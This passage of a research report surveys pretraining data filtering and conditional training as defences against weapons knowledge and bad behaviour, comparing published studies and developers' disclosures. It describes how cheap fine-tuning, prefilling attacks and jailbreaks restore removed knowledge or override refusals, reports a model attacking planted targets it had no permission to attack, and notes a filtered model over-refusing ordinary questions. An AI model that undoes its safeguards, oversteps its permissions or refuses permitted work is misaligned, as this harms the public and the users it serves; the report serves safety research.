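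A slowdown of 7,000 means that the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to model size, so the equivalent unfiltered model would have about 20 million parameters. That is smaller than any model they trained, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extrapolating beyond their results.

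The gap between the two slowdowns is also smaller when measured in loss. With the loss exponent of 0.05 used earlier, a slowdown of 30 corresponds to a loss about 19% higher, and one of 7,000 to a loss about 56% higher. Still, other tests support the difference between the methods. Models trained with token filtering scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and a Claude model rated their written answers at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Document filtering affected the written answers less.

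A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered from its pretraining data, but how well it does so seems to depend on the filtering method. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer who wants to combine filtering with refusal training would have to check that the model can still tell the two kinds of question apart.

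Filtering seems to work better for removing dangerous knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other groups that removed toxic and otherwise harmful text and found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the difference arises because exact technical knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be rude or too willing to help without knowing anything precise. If so, developers can't infer much about filtering out bad behaviour from good results on weapons knowledge.

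### How hard it is to put the knowledge back

Filtering's advantage over post-training safeguards is clearest when an attacker can change the model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on text about the target topics for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Attackers can usually undo post-training safeguards within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this kind of tampering for more than ten times as long as the best post-training safeguards, and O'Brien has said that they still performed well below the unfiltered model at the end of the fine-tuning.

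The filtered models also held up against fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles, an attack that needs no dangerous text. Their scores on the biology questions did not change, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working under the same fine-tuning. This matters for open-weight models because many people fine-tune them for ordinary reasons and might remove a safeguard by accident.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing, assuming the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. The *Deep Ignorance* models had not fully recovered the filtered knowledge after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, so a complete reversal may cost more, but hardly enough to stop a determined group.

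O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. They think getting good training text is a bigger obstacle, and note that WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. That material was fairly harmless, and dangerous text might be harder to assemble. It is unknown how much of it an attacker needs.

Maiwald and colleagues found the same weakness in specialised biology models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral sequences from the training data made the models worse at predicting those sequences but hardly affected their predictions of others. Restoring the lost ability cost at most about $80, even for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters. Attackers would have little trouble getting the data they need, because most of the relevant sequences are public.

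Larger models did need more fine-tuning to recover the removed knowledge, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that this could become a real obstacle for much larger models. Rathi and Radford, however, found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because Maiwald and colleagues pretrained every model on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. The share could therefore fall even if the absolute amount of fine-tuning rose.

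O'Brien's team also tried to supplement its filter with machine-written documents, added to the midtraining data, that contained false information about the target topics. This slowed attackers slightly at best, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. The team suspects that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better, and that text written piece by piece did not teach them a coherent false belief.

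### What filtering costs

| Study | Classifier compute | Text removed | Change in target knowledge | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 0.83% of training FLOP | 8.42% of pretraining documents | About chance in the harder format | No drop seen on four general benchmarks |
| Chen and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8% | No significant drop at the chosen threshold |
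| Rathi and Radford | "A small fraction" of pretraining | 3% to 50% of tokens in threshold tests | 7,000-fold slowdown with token removal | Slightly worse at biology, no drop in other subjects |

Running the classifier would add little to the cost of a flagship model. O'Brien's team filtered its data in about a day and a half on 80 H100s, which is at most 2,880 chip-hours. That is far more than 0.83% of the 20,000 hours that Tice and colleagues needed for a run of the same size, perhaps because some chips were idle. Even at that rate, filtering 10 trillion tokens would take about 52,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $105,000. A developer who filtered 20 times as much text as it used would pay about $2 million, less than 1% of the cost of the hypothetical $300 million run described earlier.

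The compute needed to run the classifier depends on the amount of text, not on the size of the model trained on it. If a developer makes the model ten times larger and keeps the same text, the classifier's share of the compute falls to a tenth of what it was. Few other safety methods take a smaller share of compute as models grow.

The lost text could be a much bigger drawback. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filters that select for quality, not safety, and finds that a language model trained with a lot of compute can perform best with no filter. Large developers have more compute than good text to train on, so they have a reason to keep whatever text they can. Losing a tenth of the scientific papers to a safety filter would be worse than losing a tenth of the web pages.

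Rathi and Radford show that this damage depends on the filter's precision. In models with 521 million parameters, filtering tokens removed as much medical knowledge as filtering documents, but did less damage to biology knowledge. Even their best classifier mislabelled about 11% of tokens by their own reference labels, though, and adding a few more errors made the filter much less effective. In large enough models, lowering the threshold to filter more tokens made up for a bad classifier, but it worsened performance across the board.

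### The case against filtering Claude

Anthropic has since become less enthusiastic about filtering as a defence against weapons misuse. In early 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at the company, explained why on social media. He said filtering was attractive mainly because nobody could get dangerous help from a model that lacked the knowledge, even with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around its safety training) or stolen weights. But he said that removing only the text directly about chemical and biological weapons had relatively small effects. Removing more gave mixed results, and removing enough to be effective would probably have made the model much less useful for science.

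Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, shared the post on an online forum, where O'Brien replied. O'Brien was glad that someone inside a leading developer had spoken, but he wanted more evidence before changing his mind. Wei had not said how elaborate the filter was, how much related knowledge the model had lost, or whether the tests used textbook questions or realistic tasks. O'Brien also wondered whether Anthropic had run all of these experiments or had extrapolated from simpler ones.

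Others in the discussion asked why Anthropic had sounded so much more positive in August 2025. The two accounts could be describing similar results. A fall in accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8% is a 33% reduction relative to chance, which helps show that filtering works, but it is a small effect for a developer trying to keep its flagship model from helping someone build a weapon. It isn't known whether Wei had that experiment in mind.

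#### Knowledge that arrives from outside

Wei expected filtering to matter less as AI systems do more of their own research with tools, and O'Brien's experiments support this. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

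Another participant in the forum discussion argued that filtering is redundant for closed models because even a perfectly filtered model can look things up. The developer therefore has to monitor the model's answers or train it not to misuse what it finds, and if that works, the filter is unnecessary. Anthropic relies on classifiers that screen requests and answers. Wei says the company can easily update them against new jailbreaks.

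The argument depends on monitoring working nearly all the time. Attackers find ways around it, and a filter would limit what they get when they succeed. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the knowledge has to reason about it at length, which gives monitors more text in which to detect misuse. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if search alone were enough, an attacker could search without the model. This point is less reassuring when the model can find twenty papers, understand them and explain how they fit together.

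Wei and O'Brien disagree less than it first seems, because Wei's argument is about Claude, whose weights Anthropic keeps, while O'Brien's is mostly about open-weight models, whose developers can't fall back on monitoring.

#### Damage to nearby science

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A biosecurity laboratory may need the knowledge that was filtered out of the public model, and training a second flagship model for it would cost too much. Some dangerous abilities may also be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

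O'Brien replied that the damage depends on what replaces the removed text. In his experiments, adding more general biology made up for most of the loss in harmless knowledge. He also suggested training a filtered base model for most users, then continuing to pretrain a copy on the removed text for a small group of registered scientists. Rathi and Radford report that a developer can easily reverse most of the effect of filtering this way, though doing so is still expensive for an attacker.

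Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, object that a developer would still have to run several models for customers, which wastes chips when few people use one of them. They propose keeping the sensitive knowledge in a removable part of one model.

Filtering could also be used for political censorship. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments or companies might misuse alignment techniques, notes that a word list can remove text about a historical event as easily as text about a weapon, and that a classifier can remove a viewpoint. If someone filters a public dataset this way, other developers may train on it without knowing. Publishing a filter's rules would help people check for this, but would also reveal to attackers which subjects the developer considers dangerous.

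#### What larger models might work out for themselves

A model that knows a lot of chemistry and biology might be able to reconstruct what the filter removed. Rathi and Radford mention this possibility themselves. A capable enough model might also learn a dangerous subject from the few passages the filter misses. In that case, filtering would work better as models grow, but only up to some size, after which it would work worse.

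In published experiments so far, filtering has only become more effective as models grow. In Rathi and Radford's models, the gap between filtered and unfiltered training widened with size. Roland and colleagues found the same in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, while the gap on subjects they wanted to keep stayed small. Maiwald and colleagues saw the same widening in protein models. When they removed only some virus families, performance on the families left in barely changed, which suggests that these models relied on direct examples and inferred little from related families.

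However, a filtered model can become more dangerous even as the gap between it and an unfiltered model widens. In Maiwald and colleagues' study, the gap widened because the unfiltered models improved faster, but the filtered ones improved too. On one test of the removed subject, the filtered models gained 36% as much from scaling up as the unfiltered ones did. A developer deciding whether a flagship model is safe needs to know what the filtered model can do, which a comparison with an unfiltered model doesn't show.

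Roland and colleagues also used far less compute than it takes to train a flagship model. If their biggest model had about 20 training tokens per parameter, as their mid-sized model did, training it took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is roughly 170,000 times that.

Suppose, very optimistically, that the slowdowns Rathi and Radford measured carried over unchanged to dangerous subjects in a model the size of Grok 4. With document filtering, the model would know as much about the removed subject as an unfiltered model trained with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over 700 times the compute of one run by Tice and colleagues. With token removal, it would know as much as an unfiltered model trained with 7 × 10²² FLOP, about three times the compute of that run. A developer might accept the token-filtered model as harmless on that subject but would have no reason to accept the document-filtered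 one. Nobody has published a test of either method near that size.

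## Data filtering that developers already use

OpenAI was filtering weapons-related text out of its training data at least a year before O'Brien's team and Anthropic published their experiments in August 2025. Other developers filter too, but most describe it so briefly that a reader can't tell what they removed.

### OpenAI's weapons filters

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, from August 2024, lists four targets for filtering pretraining data: child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence, and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI filtered the data with safety classifiers and its Moderation API, which customers can also use to flag harmful text. It says most of the effective testing and mitigation happens after pretraining, because filtering alone can't deal with harms that depend on context. For instance, a page on how nerve agents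 affect the body could help a doctor treat a patient or help someone plan a poisoning.

The following February, OpenAI (2025) gave a narrower description in the system card for GPT-4.5, reporting that it had removed "a highly targeted set of CBRN proliferation data" that had little or no legitimate use. This filter is built for precision and removes little that scientists would miss. It also resembles the kind of filter that Wei, at Anthropic, said had relatively small effects.

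OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 a medium risk for CBRN weapons even with the filter and its other safeguards, because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. An unfiltered GPT-4.5 might have been more dangerous, but OpenAI is not known to have trained one.

The most detailed account concerns gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), adds that OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size.

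That second step is unusual because it removes ordinary biology along with anything dangerous. Its effect is probably mild. Seeing half as much text on a subject is roughly equivalent to training on it for half as long, so the slowdown is at most about twofold, far smaller than those Rathi and Radford measured.

OpenAI then simulated an attack by fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser. The resulting model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. This was reassuring about the release, but it did not show how much the filter helped, because o3 was a stronger model to begin with. To measure that, OpenAI would have needed to fine-tune an unfiltered gpt-oss in the same way.

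OpenAI has since described filtering for its closed models in more general terms. The GPT-5 system card describes "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks", and OpenAI repeated the sentence for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026. By then, OpenAI had decided to treat GPT-5's reasoning version as highly capable in biology and chemistry, as a precaution, and to turn on extra safeguards. It would be odd to drop a working weapons filter at that point, so the filter is probably still in use, but the general wording doesn't confirm it.

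The training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, and the only target mentioned there is personal information. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI says Astra's alignment improvements range from "the composition of our pre-training data" to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. This is more surprising, because leading developers rarely say that they changed a flagship model's pretraining data to improve its behaviour rather than to limit its knowledge.

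OpenAI doesn't explain the change there. It may have removed text that encourages bad behaviour, added documents in which AI systems behave well, or adjusted the proportions of its sources. Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and planted easier targets that they had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. But OpenAI also changed the post-training, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from the pretraining data.

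### What Meta, Google and Anthropic describe

According to Meta's report on Llama 3, the company removed pages from sites that ranked as harmful under its safety standards, sites known for adult content, and sites likely to hold a lot of personal information. Filtering by website removes pornography with little computation, but it would miss a dangerous paper in a respectable journal.

Google's model cards are vaguer. For Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, the company listed deduplication, quality filtering, and safety filtering in line with its general commitments. It was more specific about Gemma, its family of open models, saying that it filtered for child sexual abuse material and personal data. In 2023, Google took the more ambitious step of adding toxicity tags to a small part of PaLM 2's pretraining text.

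Anthropic says it used several data cleaning and filtering methods for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, "including deduplication and classification". It described the data for Claude 3 in almost the same words in March 2024. Between those releases, Anthropic's researchers published their filtering experiment and Wei explained why broader filters had given disappointing results. The wording is too general to show whether Anthropic used a weapons filter for either model.

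Anthropic is more open about what it does after training. It deployed Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5, its July 2026 model. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, thinks Anthropic kept Opus 5 weaker at cyberattacks and biology partly by avoiding relevant training. He may mean reinforcement learning tasks rather than pretraining text. Leaving out tasks would be easier to reverse than filtering pretraining text, since a developer could add the tasks back without training a new base model.

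### Why Beam has no weapons filter

Beam, the open-weight model that Reflection described in November 2026, should be a good candidate for filtering weapons-related data out of pretraining, because filtering protects open-weight models more than closed ones.

But Reflection describes safety filtering with other aims. The company removed duplicate text so that the model would memorise less, filtered out sexual content, and deleted or redacted personal data. It leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" for future training data, and doesn't claim to have searched for text about pathogens or nerve agents.

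Reflection relied on post-training instead. It trained a separate copy of the base model on safety and alignment, then combined what that copy had learned with the abilities of the main model. On average across Reflection's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests. This training helps with ordinary users but not against an attacker who fine-tunes the model.

Reflection justifies this by judging Beam on marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what comparable open models already make possible. On a test of routine laboratory knowledge in molecular biology, Beam answered 48.5% of questions correctly, while two other open models, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, scored about 59%. Even if Reflection had filtered Beam heavily, someone looking for help with biology could have used one of those instead.

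The argument is reasonable for one company, but it gives every open developer a reason to wait for the others. Nobody gains much by filtering first, and an unfiltered model remains available after its developer has moved on to newer ones. The test is also a poor measure of the danger because its questions concern everyday laboratory work, which a good weapons filter would mostly keep in the training data. Beam's score therefore doesn't measure its knowledge of weapons.

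### What Europe asks developers to disclose

Some of the newest information comes from the training data summaries that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish. The form for these summaries includes a question about illegal content.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says its filtering measures "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files' digital fingerprints with those of known illegal files. OpenAI also used a US government list of piracy markets to help decide which websites to exclude. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, mentions "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking".

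Both answers are about illegal content. A published paper on how a virus becomes more transmissible is usually legal, so neither answer shows whether such papers stayed in the training data.

The table sets out what developers have disclosed about the models with the clearest descriptions.

| Model | Date of description | Targets named | Methods named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Child sexual abuse material, hate, violence, CBRN information | Moderation API, safety classifiers |
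| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | A narrow set of CBRN data, personal information, sexual content involving minors | Moderation API, safety classifiers |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Harmful content, especially on biosecurity | GPT-4o's CBRN filters, halving of some biology datasets |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Illegal content | Filtering, scoring, moderation, blocking |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Personal information, illegal content, piracy sites | Possibly keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers |
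| Beam | November 2026 | Personal data, sexual content, duplicates | Automated detection, removal and redaction |

OpenAI also states in its summary that GPT-6 Astra "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", which strengthens the case that Astra had a new base model. The same summary applies to all later releases in the model's lifecycle, so the public might not find out if OpenAI changed its filters for one of them.

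The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin scores these summaries, and its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gave the document itself 100 for completeness and 85 for transparency. A summary can get these high scores and still be uninformative about dangerous knowledge, because the form's questions barely touch on it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories commit to keeping their crawlers off websites that authorities recognise as persistent copyright infringers, but the code lets them choose their safety measures. It lists filtering and cleaning training data as one example of a safeguard, alongside others such as monitoring a model's inputs and outputs or training it to refuse. The filtering example also covers text that might give a model bad tendencies, such as reasoning that misrepresents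 how a model reached its answer. A company with good monitoring could probably satisfy the code without filtering text about weapons out of its training data.

In a 2025 report on safeguards, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, also treats data filtering as a way to limit what a model can do. The Forum can encourage its members to filter data but cannot require them to.

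Signatories to the EU code must report on their safety measures to the European Commission's AI Office, so regulators may learn more than the public. None of the developers in the table appears to have published how much text its safety filters removed, how often the filters made mistakes, or how the finished model compares with an unfiltered one.

Researchers can test what an open-weight model such as gpt-oss knows and how much fine-tuning it needs to learn the rest. If a closed model refuses a question about toxins, they can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its developer trained it to withhold the answer.

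### Viruses left out of biology models

Some developers of biological models have been much more specific. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its collaborators released in 2025, learns to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next token. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters. The developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, and then confirmed that the model predicted those genomes poorly. They kept the genomes of bacteria-infecting viruses, which have uses in medicine.

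The company EvolutionaryScale did something similar in 2024 with ESM3, a protein model. For the version whose weights it published, it removed viral sequences from the training data, along with sequences connected to a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins.

Biological sequence data is much easier to filter than a chatbot's training data because databases record which organism each sequence comes from. Engineers can exclude a whole group of organisms by its label without training a classifier, and they remove little other data by mistake.

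The decision was also easier for these models' developers. Their weights would be public, so the developers couldn't rely on monitoring. Most users could do without the missing viral data, though people who design vaccines could not. The teams were small compared with those at OpenAI or Google, so the people who worried about biosecurity probably had more say over the data.

These filters protect less than the clean removal of the ability suggests, because attackers can cheaply restore it using public sequences, as Maiwald's group did with smaller protein models. The filters are therefore better evidence that a safety method can easily enter pretraining than that it achieves much there.

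### Why these filters got through

Engineers can finish filtering the data before the run starts, so filtering adds almost nothing that could break during training. The model trains on the remaining documents just as it would on the full set, so engineers would have had little reason to suspect GPT-4.5's weapons filter when its training run crashed.

Not every kind of filtering has this advantage. Loss masking, which Rathi and Radford tested, changes the loss calculation at every training step, and no flagship developer has said it uses the method. Reflection's redaction of personal data also works within documents, but the company could do it before training began.

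Filtering also takes little compute, so compute doesn't explain which developers filter for what. At the rate O'Brien's team achieved, running a classifier over Beam's 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens would take about 124,000 chip-hours, less than 2% of the roughly 7 million that Reflection used for reinforcement learning. Reflection could easily have run a weapons classifier, so its marginal-risk argument, or a shortage of time and specialists, is a more likely reason for the delay.

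There is better evidence that developers reuse existing tools, because OpenAI could apply its GPT-4o filters to gpt-oss. OpenAI gives June 2024 as the knowledge cutoff for gpt-oss, a month after GPT-4o's release, so the filters were probably still up to date. A team proposing a new training objective has no existing tool like this to reuse.

Legal and reputational concerns probably matter even more. Every category that Reflection removed from Beam could bring a complaint from a regulator, a customer or someone whose personal data the model repeated. The weapons text, which Reflection put off filtering, is mostly legal to possess, and any harm from it would be harder to trace to the training data. Meta's list for Llama 3 has much the same emphasis. OpenAI's CBRN filters are the main exception because they are meant to prevent misuse, but for GPT-4.5 the company filtered only text that hardly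 anyone needs.

Developers can also test a filter by training two models that differ only in their data, as Anthropic did in its 2025 experiment. This is an advantage over methods whose benefits appear only after months of post-training.

It is less clear that such tests persuaded any developer to filter a flagship model. OpenAI was already using its weapons filter in 2024, and it has not published any paired runs behind that decision. A filter that removes only useless and dangerous text hardly needs a test for lost ability, because nobody expects much loss, but halving a biology dataset does need one. OpenAI has disclosed halving its biology data only for gpt-oss, a free model that was not its flagship, so weaker biology would matter less to the company.

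## Training on preference labels from the start

Filtering works less well on bad behaviour than on dangerous knowledge. Conditional training, which tags bad text instead of removing it, is another way to shape behaviour. The best-known experiments are in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which argued that removing all undesirable text would weaken models that already have too little good text to train on, and that a preference is easier to teach from the start than to add later.

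### How the labels enter training

The method cuts each document into segments, which are sentences in prose and lines in computer code. A reward model, or sometimes a simple program, gives each segment x_i a score R(x_i) for how well it meets the preference. That score decides which of two new tokens goes in front of the segment:

c_i = "good" if R(x_i) ≥ t, otherwise "bad"

where t is a threshold that the developer chooses. The model then trains on the tagged document with the usual next-token loss, here added up over the whole document:

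L = −ln p(c_1, x_1, c_2, x_2, …, c_n, x_n)

Suppose a document reads, "The council met on Tuesday. Only an idiot would have voted for the plan." A classifier gives the first sentence a 0.0005 probability of being toxic and the second a 0.9 probability. Each sentence's score is the negative of its probability, so the scores are −0.0005 and −0.9. With a threshold of −0.01, the first sentence scores above it and gets a good tag in front, while the second scores below it and gets a bad tag.

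The bad tag comes before the word "idiot", so the model can use it to predict rude text. If the model gives the word a probability of 12%, where a model trained without tags would have given 10%, its loss on that token is 2.12 instead of 2.30. From other sentences it learns that such words almost never follow a good tag. To use the model, the developer starts its output with a good tag, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed good tags in training.

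A pretraining team can't directly compare the loss of a tagged model with that of an untagged one, because the tags make some words easier to predict but the model has to predict the tags too. To put the method on its scaling ladder, the team would first have to agree on which tokens to count in the loss.

### The 2023 experiments

Korbak's team tested three preferences. They scored toxicity with Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments. For personal data, a program counted items such as email addresses and phone numbers. For code, a style checker counted violations of PEP 8, the Python style guide.

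The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Each run took about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the formula used earlier, which would be two to five hours on one H100 and cost less than $10 today.

The team compared conditional training with four other ways of using the same scores, and with ordinary pretraining.

| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Tags every segment as good or bad | No other method beat it on both behaviour and ability in any of the three tasks |
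| Filtering | Drops documents with a low average score and repeats the rest | Behaviour nearly as good or better, but the largest loss of ability on personal data and code style |
| Unlikelihood training | Makes the actual words of bad segments less likely | Large improvement on toxicity, slight on the other two |
| Reward-weighted regression | Gives high-scoring segments more weight in the loss | Slight improvement, with a significant loss of ability |
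| Advantage-weighted regression | Weights segments by how far they beat the score the model expected | Much the same as reward-weighted regression |

The researchers had each model write 4,096 short passages and scored them. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about 92% lower. The scores were still falling when training ended, which suggests that more data would have lowered them further.

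Detoxify, the classifier that labelled the training text, also graded the finished models. A rude passage that it missed would get a good tag in training and a good score in the test, so a model that learned to write such passages would look better than it was.

Ability was harder to measure in such small models. The team mainly measured how far each model's predictions were from GPT-3's, which favours models trained the way GPT-3 was. Conditional training did slightly better than ordinary pretraining on a test of understanding passages and came close on a set of language tasks. It did worse at writing working Python programs. Only filtering closed the gap with ordinary pretraining on that task, and only on one of the two measures. Coding is one of the main things developers now sell, so a pretraining team would probably look at that result first.

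The models also faced an automated attacker, a version of OpenAI's InstructGPT that wrote prompts designed to produce bad output. It built on its most successful prompts over ten rounds. After the last round, conditional training still did up to ten times better than ordinary pretraining on toxicity and personal data. But the attacker kept making progress against every method and showed no sign of stopping.

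#### Labels throughout training or only at the end

Developers normally teach preferences after pretraining, so Korbak and colleagues also tested models that trained on ordinary text first and switched to tagged text later. One group switched halfway through, with 1.66 billion tokens left, and another after 90% of the run, with about 300 million left. On personal data, the average score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags for the second half and 0.0023 with tags for the last tenth. The paper describes the difference between the first and last scores as two to three times, but it is about 1.8 times.

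Even the shorter of these fine-tuning stages was long for the time, since developers typically spent less than 2% of their training tokens on fine-tuning. Using tags throughout training also made the models harder to attack. On personal data, the attacker needed ten rounds to damage the model pretrained with tags as much as it damaged a fine-tuned model in one round.

Still, the experiment can't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of seeing more labels. The model trained with tags throughout saw ten times as much tagged text as the one that switched to tags 90% of the way through training. The team concluded that alignment depends closely on how much feedback a model receives.

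The fine-tuning used for comparison was also weaker than modern post-training. The researchers tried reinforcement learning but left it out because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning in their experiments. Developers have since become much better at reinforcement learning. In an online summary of the paper, the team acknowledged that its method would probably need more data than reinforcement learning from human feedback to produce a usable assistant, but hoped that tags would reduce how much of that training was needed.

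### Writing safety judgements into the text

Later researchers combined tags with other changes to the data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), by Maini and colleagues, describes filtering harmful text, rewriting some of it into safer forms, and adding harmfulness tags to the unsafe text that remained. In one rewriting prompt, a language model turns a harmful passage into a conversation between a parent and a middle-school-aged child. The parent has to explain why the ideas are sensitive, and every sentence must be harmless even out of context.

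The resulting model, SafeLM, has 1.7 billion parameters. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Safe Data* that SafeLM's tags are at random positions in the unsafe text, so a tag can come before the content it should mark. The tags are therefore much less effective without SafeBeam, a special procedure for choosing the next token when the model is in use.

Li's group at Tsinghua University proposed a more regular scheme, Safety Reflection Pretraining. It splits each document into segments of up to 100 words. After each segment, a classifier with 0.6 billion parameters adds a short verdict of safe or unsafe, and unsafe verdicts include a category such as violence. An unsafe verdict also ends the text, so the model learns to stop there. Korbak's scheme uses tags to label the text that follows, whereas this one trains the model to judge what it has just written.

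#### Harm learned from harmless text

Part of the argument for this scheme comes from experiments with 135-million-parameter models in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. The models were allowed to learn that a drug causes heart failure, because patients need to know about side effects. They were supposed to refuse when someone who wanted to hurt a person asked which drug would cause it. Filtering removed every statement that went in the harmful direction, from the effect to the drug.

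The filtered model still worked out many of the harmful answers. It gave them in 30.6% of prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. After further training on harmless data, it gave them 43.2% of the time. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both figures close to zero, but it cut accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. The model trained on filtered data and regular verdicts gave harmful answers in 7.6% of prefilling attacks and 2.2% of the time after further training, and it got 75% of the safe questions right.

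This clearly shows that a model can assemble harmful answers from permitted facts, which is a problem for any filter. But the artificial world makes this unusually easy, because the model only has to reverse a simple relation. Planning a real attack with a pathogen takes many more steps.

#### Results on real text

The main experiment used 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. All of them, including one with only ordinary safety training after pretraining, refused almost every plain harmful request. But after the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmful examples, the ordinary model and SafeLM complied with more than 75% of harmful requests, SafeLM with its special procedure complied with over 60%, and the model with regular verdicts complied with 7%.

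That 7% depends on the developer controlling the fine-tuning. The researchers mixed about 30 examples from the original fine-tuning data into the attacker's data, and began each of the model's answers with the opening of a verdict. Without these two protections, the figure rose to 79.5%. Even fine-tuning on ordinary mathematics problems raised it from zero to 20.75%. The method is therefore of little use for open-weight models, because their developers don't control how others fine-tune them.

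Li and colleagues also trained a model that learned to give verdicts only in post-training. It caught 80.4% of unsafe responses, and 2.3% of its alarms were false. The model that had learned from the start of pretraining caught 91.2%, but 5.1% of its alarms were false. A developer with hundreds of millions of users would notice the extra interruptions.

Regular verdicts gave the best protection at every model size the group tried, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. But models that learned verdicts only in post-training got better at them quickly as size increased, and the gap narrowed. If that continues, a flagship model might gain little from learning verdicts earlier. The group suggests that developers could add verdicts to only the later part of the pretraining text.

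A closed developer also has the simpler option of leaving pretraining unchanged and using the classifier that produced the labels to screen the finished model's answers, much as Anthropic already screens Claude's.

### What Google has disclosed

Google tried the idea in a commercial model almost immediately. Its report on PaLM 2, released in May 2023, described control tokens that mark how toxic a piece of text is. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open pretraining dataset, says that Google identified toxic text with the Perspective API, a tool for scoring comments, but did not explain the method in enough detail to reproduce it. For example, the report left out the threshold and the length of text that each score covered.

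Korbak and colleagues treat PaLM 2 as a follow-up to their work, and say it achieved good results on toxicity with only a fraction of the pretraining data tagged. If so, a developer can avoid most of the labelling. Google also advertised the result to customers, saying that PaLM 2 "has built-in control over toxic generation".

The idea also appears in Google DeepMind's model cards for two later flagships. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) and the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) both list "conditional pre-training" among the measures taken against risks, between dataset filtering and supervised fine-tuning. Neither card explains the term, so readers can't tell which preferences Google labelled, how much text carried labels, or whether Gemini starts its answers with the equivalent of a "good" tag.

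The Gemini 3 Pro card is the better evidence because it says the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one. Google must therefore have pretrained it separately and, if the card is accurate, used some form of conditional training in a flagship run. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* says that model is based on Gemini 3 Pro, so it would have inherited whatever Gemini 3 Pro learned from the tags.

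However, both cards list the same six measures in the same words, so the list looks like standard text that Google may not revise for each model. "Conditional pre-training" might also refer to labels for something else, such as page quality. Most likely, Google kept using something like PaLM 2's toxicity tags, on an unknown scale. That would make it the only leading developer known to have used preference labels in training a flagship model, but it has published too little about the practice for others to learn from it.

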